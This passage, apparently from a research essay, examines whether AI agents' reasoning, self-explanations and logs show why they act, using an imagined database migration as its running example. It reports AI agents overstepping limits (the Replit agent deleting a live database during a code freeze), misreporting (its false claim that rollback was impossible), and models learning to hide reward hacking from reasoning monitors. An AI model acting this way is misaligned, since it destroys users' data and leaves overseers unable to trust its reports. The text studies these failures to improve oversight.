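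The school mathematics questions had altered numbers, while the others had misleading sentences, so the type of error could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also tried altered numbers on hard arithmetic. Gemma followed the altered numbers in 64.5% of hard arithmetic cases, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics. It followed misleading sentences in 18.6% of hard arithmetic cases, compared with 6.5% in school mathematics.

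Some of the exact percentages are doubtful. Human reviewers judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of a random sample of hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The figures for ignoring an error and for correcting it are even less stable, because they depend heavily on the wording of the labelling model's instructions. But the reviewers' results ranked the tasks in the same order as the table, with 15% for multiple-choice knowledge and none for school mathematics.

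The meaning of this order is less certain. A model may follow an error on a hard question because its answer depends on the written steps, or because it can't detect the error. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their measure combines task difficulty with model competence. Either way, Khanzadeh's results no longer look like evidence against written reasoning in general. A model that has learned what causes climate change doesn't need to work it out, while mathematics, where Khanzadeh found far fewer unchanged answers, requires intermediate results.

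### Tasks that are too hard without writing

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) builds on this observation to argue that written reasoning can be trusted in certain cases. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model doesn't need to write down what it can work out while producing a single token. But if a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write them on the scratchpad, where others can read them. The forms of misbehaviour that worry researchers most, such as planning covert sabotage, are probably complex enough to require the scratchpad.

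On this view, the hints in earlier tests were a poor stand-in for dangerous behaviour, because a model can take in "the professor says A" without any working. METR ran a planting test with 131 clues of varying difficulty, which it measured by asking each model to solve the clues without reasoning. The test used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. One of the harder clues was a note in a code history that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

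In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been mislabelled.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which accepts reasoning that either shows every major step or mentions the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and later wonder what 16 plus 7 is. This reasoning counts as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model lied about where it came from. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

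The right definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to catch a cheating model can use the calculation. A developer who wants to know why an agent took a step needs the source, and the dream would mislead them.

METR also tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning and the answer that a clue had been used, without seeing the clue. The detecting model caught 99.3% of cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. The detection rate was still about 99% for the easiest clues, which models often failed to mention. A clue's influence can therefore be detected from reasoning that does not mention it, perhaps because the answer does not follow from the written steps.

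A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would be a problem for agents that take many steps. If the same rates applied to individual steps and one step in 1,000 were improper, the detector would nearly always catch it, but it would also flag about 38 proper steps. METR's experiment also favoured the detector by using an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues and by excluding clues that they used inconsistently.

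Some evidence comes from agents doing real work. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check software-writing agents for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. GPT-4o was much better at detecting it when it could read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs.

Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they asked GPT-5.6-Luna to spot answers tailored to a person's views. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, access to the reasoning raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the views came from the user's message, but did not clearly improve it when they came from a tool. The difficulty argument would explain this contrast, since exploiting a test suite usually takes planning and agreeing with someone does not. But the studies also differ in their models and monitors, so this explanation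 is unproven.

This argument offers less protection as models improve, because they can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues tested this ability on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The question length at which models reach this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If the trend continues, models will no longer need to show their working to use some of the clues that required it in 2025.

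Many decisions about the order of steps are already below that limit. A person who sees that the migration has finished needs only a few seconds to decide whether to check the new table or delete the old one. A strong model can probably make this choice without any written reasoning, so the text before the delete command may not contain the reason. The text is more likely to be informative when the decision takes more work, such as figuring out from a long history which of several sub-agents have finished.

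### Training that changes what models write

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative if that reasoning affects the model's reward. Google estimated this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

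If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks missing from the reasoning would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those mentioned in it fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a decrease in hacking.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

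Avoiding such pressure does not guarantee openness. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when Anthropic trained models on tasks with exploitable grading, the models learned to exploit it and, on most of the tasks, almost never mentioned doing so. Training the models to make better use of their reasoning made it more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

A model may write down a possible motive without making clear whether it affected what the model did. Suppose a model in training must choose between the answer it believes is right and the one it thinks the grader expects. It writes that giving the expected answer would keep training from changing its values. It then appears to dismiss this thought, but gives the expected answer anyway.

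The thought about training may have influenced the answer even though the model appeared to dismiss it. Or the model may have chosen the expected answer for a more ordinary reason, such as to get a good grade. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the passage about training, have the model continue many times from that point, and compare its answers with those it gives when the passage is present. If it chose the expected answer equally often with and without the passage, the written passage was probably not the cause, but the same consideration could still have influenced the model without appearing in the text.

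## Can an agent say afterwards why it acted?

The morning after the migration, the developer finds the old table gone and asks the agent why it deleted the table before checking the row counts. The agent replies that it took the successful migration as sufficient proof and should have checked the counts first. Reasoning written before the deletion might have influenced it, but this explanation was written afterwards, so it is useful only if it accurately describes what led the agent to delete the table.

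### What the model has to work with

The scaffold adds the developer's question to the end of the context like any other message, and the model writes an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes this as "simply another execution of the language model". The procedure doesn't make the model consult the computation that produced the delete command. Sarkar calls such answers *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

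The agent's answer also depends on what is still in its context. By the next morning, the scaffold may have replaced the early part of the run with a summary, and some scaffolds discard written reasoning once the agent has finished its turn. If the notice about dropping the old table was lost this way, the model could only guess that it was the reason. The user may also have switched models overnight, so that the new model is explaining a command another model wrote.

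The context now also contains things that were not there at the time, including the delete command, the late row count and the developer's question. The model can infer a likely explanation from these, as could a person reading the trace or a second model of the kind used in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026). The explanation may well be right, but it is inferred from a record the developer already has.

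Some causes leave no trace in the context. If "count" and "delete" were both likely next tokens, the agent deleted rather than counted partly because of a random draw. The context contains only the resulting command, and in the text the model learned from, people seldom explain a decision by saying they could easily have done the opposite.

Sarkar concludes that if a model has no access to information about how it produced an output, its explanation cannot reflect that information. This is correct, but a model may have such access. It computes activations at every token, and its later computations can draw on them. If the context is intact, the activations from the moment of the delete command are still available, or the model can compute nearly the same ones again from the same text. An explanation given afterwards could therefore draw on what led to the action, but experiments are needed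 to establish whether explanations do so.

### The Replit agent's confession

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent must not change anything without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

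When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, violated his instructions and panicked in response to empty queries. It also wrote that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data.

The claim about the rollback was false. The Register's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), quotes Lemkin's post that the agent had called a rollback impossible but "the rollback did work". Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Replit's documentation already said rollbacks covered database changes. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, so it may have been guessing about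 a product feature. A user who believed it could have given up on recoverable data.

The panic is much harder to assess. Empty query results may well have preceded the deletion and contributed to it, and a full trace would show whether they came first. The word "panicked" adds a motive, and nobody has published evidence for it. People often describe their own bad decisions this way, so a model trained on their writing is likely to produce the word whether or not anything in its computation resembled panic. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz similarly argue that chatbots produce apologies by echoing the kinds of things people say.

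The questioning may also have encouraged a confession. The agent admitted to panicking "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware, and Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. That request presupposes serious wrongdoing and encourages an answer in the same tone. The command and the confession may also have come from different models, because Lemkin's agent ran on both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

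An investigator could test the agent's account by restoring the context from just before the deletion, making the queries return data, and seeing whether the agent still deletes the database. Outsiders can't do this because, according to The Stack, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

### Doing a sum one way and describing another

Researchers can check an explanation directly when they have an independent view of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the answer and the other to work out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

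Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. The same could apply to agents. People have written many accounts of why programmers do things in a certain order, and a model could reproduce these accounts even if its own order had a different cause.

This is one example from an older model, and the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. They also needed a few hours to understand the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could routinely check an agent's explanations this way.

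### What would have changed the decision?

The developer could ask what would have had to be different for the agent to check first, which is a more testable question. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well seven models answer such questions about simple predictions.

In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers could ask about every one and map exactly where each model's prediction changed. They asked each model to alter each person's details so that its prediction would flip. To check the answer, they gave the altered details to the same model in a fresh context. Two other tasks involved house prices and heart disease.

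When the only requirement was to reverse the prediction, the altered details did so in an average of 97.14% of income cases. But the changes were often needlessly large. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house's details so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes.

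When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate in the income task fell to 36.30%. Across all tasks, the models identified a smallest sufficient change in 14.9% of cases, compared with 2.89% without being asked for one. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the reason in 30 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model designed for long reasoning, and found no explicit attempt to predict what it would do. It often wrote about the predictions as if another system had made them. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour barely helped, raising its success rate on house prices from 21.44% to 23.34%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91.4% of its failed answers in the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The models designed for long reasoning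 were also nearly perfect at judging which of several changes was smallest.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models were often wrong about what would change their predictions. Neither study covers the latest models, although general ability made no clear difference among the seven that Mayne and colleagues tested.

Both studies concern single predictions. The database agent's equivalent of the enormous house would be "I would have checked first if you had forbidden me to delete anything." This is probably true, but it doesn't help the developer. "I would have checked first if there had been nothing in the migration output about dropping the table" would be much more useful, but the results on smallest changes suggest that answers this specific are often wrong.

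### Models that know something about themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that models can also learn to report facts about themselves that an outsider would struggle to infer. The researchers trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

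The researchers then compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with predictions of that behaviour by another model trained on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match.

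*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) interprets such comparisons differently. Two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, and this alone could make each better at predicting itself. Even if the advantage is real, a model could predict its output by working it out internally and reading off the requested property, without knowing why it would give that output. The models also struggled with questions about long outputs, such as stories, which makes it less likely that an agent could account for hundreds of steps.

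Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking for reasons. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on 5,000 examples of choices by imaginary people. In one set, Macbeth was shopping for a flat, and each flat had five attributes, such as its size and ceiling height. Macbeth chose the flat with the higher score:

score = Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

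Here oᵢ is the flat's value on attribute i, and ωᵢ is the weight Macbeth gives that attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random and never showed them to the models. They then estimated each model's actual weights from thousands of new choices and asked that model, in separate contexts, how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reports from the original models, without the new preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised them for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

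The weights describe what drives the models' choices, so this is good evidence that a model can report some of the reasons for its decisions. But the reports are far from complete, because a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting, since training a model to have a preference may simply have made it more likely to say it has that preference.

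The models in this study described standing preferences rather than explaining something they had just done. An agent with the same ability might correctly report that it tends to delete old tables right after a migration. That would be useful to know, but it would not show whether this tendency or the notice in the migration output caused the deletion that night.

### Training a model to explain its computations

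Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on explanations that interpretability methods had produced. The models learned to answer three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what a feature inside the model represents, how replacing part of its activations would affect the output, and how removing part of the input, such as a hint, would affect the output. For the database agent, the third kind of question would be whether it would still have deleted the table without the notice.

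In the first task, another language model scored how closely each description matched the reference description, from 0 to 100. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain the original scored 76.2, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. An untrained copy scored 40.1, even when the researchers counted only the best of five attempts. They also found signs of an advantage for self-explanation in the other two tasks.

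However, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as the model's own copy, scoring 77.0. A closely related model can therefore explain a model just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar internals. A developer might be able to use this by keeping a trained copy to explain the agent while leaving the agent unchanged, which is how Li and colleagues set up their experiment. But they tested questions with a single output, not runs with many steps.

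A model may not mention an influence even if it can identify it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports that fine-tuned models struggled to name factors they had correctly identified as influential, even when explicitly prompted to explain their decisions. A developer may therefore learn more by asking the agent about a specific line in the context than by asking an open question.

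### Reporting an injected concept

If the database agent says it acted because of the notice in the migration output, it may be describing its own computation, or it may just be reading the notice in the context and guessing that it mattered. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria for telling introspection from such guesses. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This influence must stay inside the model, which excludes inferences from text the model has already written. Finally, the model must internally represent the state, and the report must come from that representation rather than directly from the state.

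To meet the third criterion, researchers need an internal state that leaves no sign in the text. They can create one through *concept injection*, which means adding the pattern of activations for a concept while the model is running. They then ask the model about its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Jack Lindsey that Anthropic first published in October 2025, found that models could answer accurately in some circumstances. Lindsey also warns that models' apparent introspection is often an illusion and that nothing like injection happens in training or ordinary use.

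*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closest to an after-the-fact explanation. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and asked the model about it in the second turn. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could not detect the injection from the text. Under some prompts, its responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper's explanation is that the injected representation persisted and later processing read it. This counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's argument, since some information about an earlier computation was evidently accessible.

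The result is modest, though, and *Latent Introspection* does not claim that models have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves. Researchers still disagree about how much models can detect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a work by Lederman and Mahowald titled *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, which is hard to reconcile with reports that identify the particular concept.

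None of these experiments asked a model to explain the order of its actions. To explain its own, the database agent would have to identify what influenced it at one step among hundreds, compare that with what would have led it to check first, and describe the difference. Reporting that someone injected a concept one turn earlier is a much simpler task. The results make it plausible that training could produce better explanations of agents' actions, but they don't show that today's agents give such explanations.

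### People also give wrong reasons

People can be wrong about why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they gave other reasons for their choice, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Giving an invented reason without intending to deceive is called *confabulation*.

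Later studies of people have had mixed results. According to Plunkett and colleagues, some found that people report the weights behind their choices quite accurately, with a correlation of about 0.80 at best. Their own models came close to that after training, at 0.74 and 0.75. But similar scores on one kind of choice do not show that people and models produce their reports in the same way, or that they would be equally reliable when explaining why they deleted a database.

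The comparison with people can also make an agent's account seem more human than the evidence allows. A person who says they panicked may be wrong about whether panic caused their mistake, but there is usually little doubt that people can panic. It is unproven that the Replit agent panicked at all. Human confabulation is also no reason to accept an agent's explanation without checking it, since accident investigators do not normally determine the cause by asking only the person who was at the controls.

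An agent's explanation is also easier to check than a shopper's. A developer who has saved the agent's context can rerun it without the line the agent gave as its reason, but nobody can return the shoppers to the moment before they chose and rearrange the stockings.

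## What do step-by-step logs record, and what do they leave out?

To rerun an agent from the moment before an action, a developer needs a copy of the model's context at that moment, and many logs don't contain one. With the default settings of one widely available standard, a log of the database job would show that the agent ran a command at 14:02, but not that the command deleted a table.

A log is still usually the best evidence about a run. The scaffold writes it while running the tools, so the record of the deletion doesn't depend on the model's account of it. (An agent with permission to edit its own log could falsify it.)

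### Spans

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for the records that software produces as it runs. The basic unit is a *span*, which records one operation, its start and end times, and the larger operation it was part of. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the spans for agents. An agent's run is one span, which contains a span for each request to the model and each tool call. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's run is another span inside the first.

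| Span | Operation | Usual fields | Fields the developer must turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent or sub-agent | Agent name and version, conversation ID, model | Instructions, messages, tool descriptions |
| `chat` | One request to the model | Model requested, model that answered, temperature, token counts | Instructions, messages, tool descriptions |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name, call ID, type of error if it failed | Arguments and result |

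The fields in the last column contain most of what a reader needs to understand the run. OpenTelemetry leaves them off by default because they are often large and may contain private data, which raises storage costs and legal problems. It suggests recording them directly in the log when testing a product before release. For products in use, it recommends storing the text separately with its own access controls and logging only a reference to it.

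The conventions are unfinished, so field names and defaults may change. They have moved to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure.

### The database job as a log

The invented excerpt below is from the log of the run in which the agent deleted the old table too early. All its spans belong to one `invoke_agent` span.

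| Start and end | Span | Default fields | Contents, if turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:05:19–13:12:40 | `execute_tool` | `run_command` | Back up the database. Result: "backup complete" |
| *(earlier steps omitted)* | | | |
| 13:44:02–13:44:11 | `chat` | 171,300 tokens in, 290 out | Calls the migration script |
| 13:44:11–14:02:30 | `execute_tool` | `run_command` | Migrate the records. Result: "finished, 0 errors…" (cut after 200 characters) |
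| 14:02:30–14:02:41 | `chat` | 14,800 tokens in, 260 out | "The migration finished without errors, so the old table is no longer needed." |
| 14:02:41–14:02:42 | `execute_tool` | `run_command` | Delete the old table. Result: "ok" |
| 14:02:42–14:03:05 | `chat` | 15,100 tokens in, 240 out | "Now I will check the row counts." |
| 14:03:05–14:03:07 | `execute_tool` | `run_command` | Count the rows in the new table. Result: 48,211 |

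With only the default fields, the log shows four successful calls to the same tool. It doesn't show that the agent deleted a table, so no program could test the log against the rule "no deletion until a check has run". If the developer had given the agent a separate tool called `delete_table`, even the default log would have shown the mistake.

With content logging turned on, a reader can tell that the backup finished before the migration began and that the agent deleted the old table before counting the rows. Parallel tool calls didn't cause this order, because the model had already received the result of the deletion when it requested the count. By then the count could not be checked against the old table, so the reader needs an earlier count or the backup to know whether 48,211 is the right number.

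The token counts show that the model's input shrank from 171,300 to 14,800 tokens during the migration, so something shortened the context just before the model chose to delete the table.

But the reader can't tell whether the instruction to check first was in the text that disappeared. The reader also can't look for the notice about dropping the old table, because the log has only the first 200 characters of the migration output. The log doesn't rule out any of the explanations that were already plausible.

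### The context the model received

Recording the full input for every request takes a lot of space, because each request repeats most of the one before. If the context grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, the last request contains 200,000 tokens, but all the requests together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million. A developer can save most of that space by storing each message once and rebuilding the context from those messages. This works only if nothing removes or rewrites earlier messages during the run.

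Long runs often involve removing earlier material from the model's context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method in which the provider's servers replace the oldest tool results with placeholder text once the conversation passes a set length. The model can then see that it ran a row count an hour ago, but not what the count was. The scaffold's own copy of the conversation may still contain the number, so a log of what the scaffold sent can differ from what the model received.

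In a 100-turn web-search test, Anthropic found that context editing, which removes text from an agent's context, cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context limit.

*Compaction* goes further by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the developer can request the summary or let the provider create it automatically when the input reaches a certain size. The model then continues from the summary, so an instruction such as "check the row counts before deleting anything" remains in the context only if the summary includes it. The scaffold receives the summary and can save it. In the database example, an investigator could probably tell from the saved summary whether the agent still had the instruction.

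### Hidden reasoning

According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns a Claude model's raw written reasoning. By default, Claude 5 and later models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only Anthropic can read. Developers can instead request a readable summary, which a different model writes. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning in the session logs on his own computer.

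OpenAI has a similar policy. Its guide *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, says the company reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but does not expose their text. Summaries are available on request, but they haven't always been dependable for agents. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, acknowledged that the older model o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools.

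This limits how far a developer can apply the research on written reasoning. METR's argument about hard tasks, for example, applies to the full reasoning, but a summary may leave out some steps. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the model that writes them might not treat a passing remark about the notice in the migration output as a key idea.

Progress updates can also be mistaken for reasoning. Several recent Claude models write short updates between tool calls about what they found and what they will do next. If a developer turns on summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic states that the two can't be told apart. The sentence "the old table is no longer needed" in the log could be either. If it is a progress update, the model wrote it for the person watching, and it may have little to do with how the model reached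 its decision.

Developers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can record all of its reasoning, but they need to save it at each step. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, advises dropping earlier reasoning from the context once the model has given a final answer. A copy of the last context would therefore lack much of the run's reasoning.

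### Rerunning an agent whose reasoning is encrypted

Encrypted reasoning can still help with a rerun if the developer kept it, because the scaffold can send it back and the provider can decrypt it for the model. OpenAI explains that when a company has turned off storage or has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data, the scaffold has to ask for the encrypted reasoning in each request and save it.

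Anthropic now also rejects any request that changes something that came before a piece of encrypted reasoning, unless the developer agrees to have that reasoning removed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that people had edited earlier messages to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, which they could then use to train a rival model. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

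Some tests of the database agent remain easy. The developer can delete the notice from the end of the migration output and have the model choose its next step again, because no reasoning comes after the edited line. It is harder to test whether a clearer instruction at the start would have prevented the early deletion. Changing the instruction affects everything after it, so the rerun loses all the reasoning from the original run. If the agent then checks first, either the new instruction or the missing reasoning could be responsible. To separate the two, the developer would need to compare this rerun with another that has the old instruction and also lacks the reasoning.

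Even with a complete copy of the log, an outside investigator would have to run these tests through the company's own account. On the two models mentioned above, as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. A request from any other account goes through, but the model doesn't receive the reasoning.

### Alternatives, versions and settings

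A log records the command the model wrote but not the ones it nearly wrote. The fields listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* don't include the probabilities of other tokens. The log of the deletion would look the same whether the model had a 27% or a 99% chance of starting to write "delete". The difference matters to the developer because at 27%, the next run would probably go well without any changes.

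A model's name in a log can also be ambiguous. Developers often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version responds. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the version that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. A log with only the requested name may not be enough to identify the version months later, because the name could then refer to a newer one.

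OpenTelemetry also has fields for the temperature and for the *seed*, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result. Some providers no longer let developers choose such settings. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, and from version 2026-10-21 of its programming interface, Anthropic rejects requests that set a temperature at all, so developers using these models can't lower it to make a rerun more repeatable. OpenTelemetry's list also has no field for how many other users' requests the server was processing at the time, which can affect choices between nearly equal options.

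### The order of overlapping calls

Timestamps can fail to show the order of events when calls overlap. Suppose the scaffold had sent the row count and the deletion together at 14:02:41, and the deletion had returned first. The log would show when the scaffold sent each command and received its result, but not whether the database read the old table before deleting it. The database's own log might show that order.

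Logs can also show events in the wrong order when sub-agents run on different machines, because the machines' clocks may disagree. If two clocks differ by half a second, events a fifth of a second apart can appear reversed.

A more reliable method is to look at what each request contained. If the result of one call was in the context when the model made another, the first call finished before the second began, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise. In the invented log, this confirms that the deletion came before the count. The method requires a record of the messages, which the default fields don't include.

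### A packet of evidence

Adding more fields gives a reader more material, but someone still has to find the relevant parts. Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation of an agent's behaviour come as a "minimal explanation packet" with three parts:

- the explanation itself, such as a trace that links the agent's reasoning to its actions;
- the evidence behind it, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results;
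- signs of whether it is reliable, such as automatic checks for known faults or the results of a replay.

For the database job, a packet might contain the claim that the notice caused the agent to delete the table, the full migration output, and the results of ten reruns without the notice. The reruns are the most valuable part, since without them the claim is only plausible. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their analysis but did not test whether it helps people find the right explanation.

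As evidence that traces are useful, they report that losing track of the current state was linked to failure in the airline tasks. GPT-5 labelled the faults from the traces without knowing which runs had succeeded.

The link is based on few runs. The reported percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's table of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The researchers examined six kinds of fault, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance. They found no such link on a second benchmark of 33 web-search tasks, but only two of those runs succeeded, so this is weak evidence against the link.

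### Turning a trace into a narrative

Most people affected by an agent's mistake won't read hundreds of logged steps, so a developer might ask a language model to summarize them. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* tests how well this works on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. It compares asking a model directly for an explanation with a method that first builds a structured report.

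To build the report, a model splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it judges whether the agent acted as if it had met each requirement, and whether anything in the trace supports that. The model must cite a particular place in the trace for every positive judgement, and ordinary software discards any judgement that lacks such a citation. A model then writes the narrative from the report alone.

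In the database job, one requirement would be that the row counts match. The agent deleted the old table as if they did, but no count in the trace supports this. The report would label the requirement "ungrounded" at that step, which describes the mistake precisely.

The researchers had people build reference reports by hand for 32 traces and scored the automatic reports against them:

score = (requirements that match the reference) / (all requirements in the reference)

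A requirement counted as a match only if every detail was right. The structured method scored 0.816 on average. When the same model filled in the same form in one go, it scored 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero. This strict scoring makes the comparison harsh on the simpler method.

The structured method scored 0.644 on a set of older traces that showed no explicit tool calls, compared with 0.842 and 0.904 on traces from the other two agents. Less detailed logs may have caused the lower score, but the agents also differed in other ways.

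Human raters judged 46% of the directly requested narratives to be unfaithful to the trace. They rated only 31% of these narratives positively overall, compared with 97% of those written from structured reports. Yet they considered 73% of the direct narratives reasonably complete, so an account can seem thorough while misdescribing what the agent did. The ratings cover traces from only 12 questions.

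An automatic judge was much less critical than people. Of the direct narratives that both had rated, it gave 83% a positive overall rating, while people gave 22% a positive rating. It did better when it could compare a narrative with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful. A developer who uses one model to write explanations and another to approve them should therefore give the second model something to check them against.

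### True to the log, wrong about the cause

Both studies measured accuracy against the trace. The human raters checked whether the narratives matched what the agents had done, and GPT-5 looked for faults in the recorded steps. Neither study tested whether an explanation correctly identified the cause of an action. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* acknowledges that its method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log.

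The method also uses the agent's next step to infer what the agent took to be settled. The deletion would imply that the agent treated the row counts as verified. That is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but an agent that had lost the instruction to check the counts would behave the same way without having concluded anything about them.

Suppose that, according to the narrative for the database run, the agent deleted the old table because the migration had finished without errors. This explanation matches the migration output, the agent's own words and the order of the commands, so a careful rater with the full log would have no reason to reject it. But the explanation is wrong if the agent deleted the table because compaction had removed the instruction to check first. A developer who relied on it would then fix the migration script and leave the compaction unchanged.

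## Can the step that caused a result be found in the trace?

A developer with a trace of several hundred steps often starts by asking at which step the run went wrong, a narrower question than why the agent acted as it did. Researchers call the search for that step *failure attribution*, and they mostly have language models do it by reading the finished trace. On long traces, the best methods of 2026 still pick the wrong step about two-thirds of the time.

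### Which step counts

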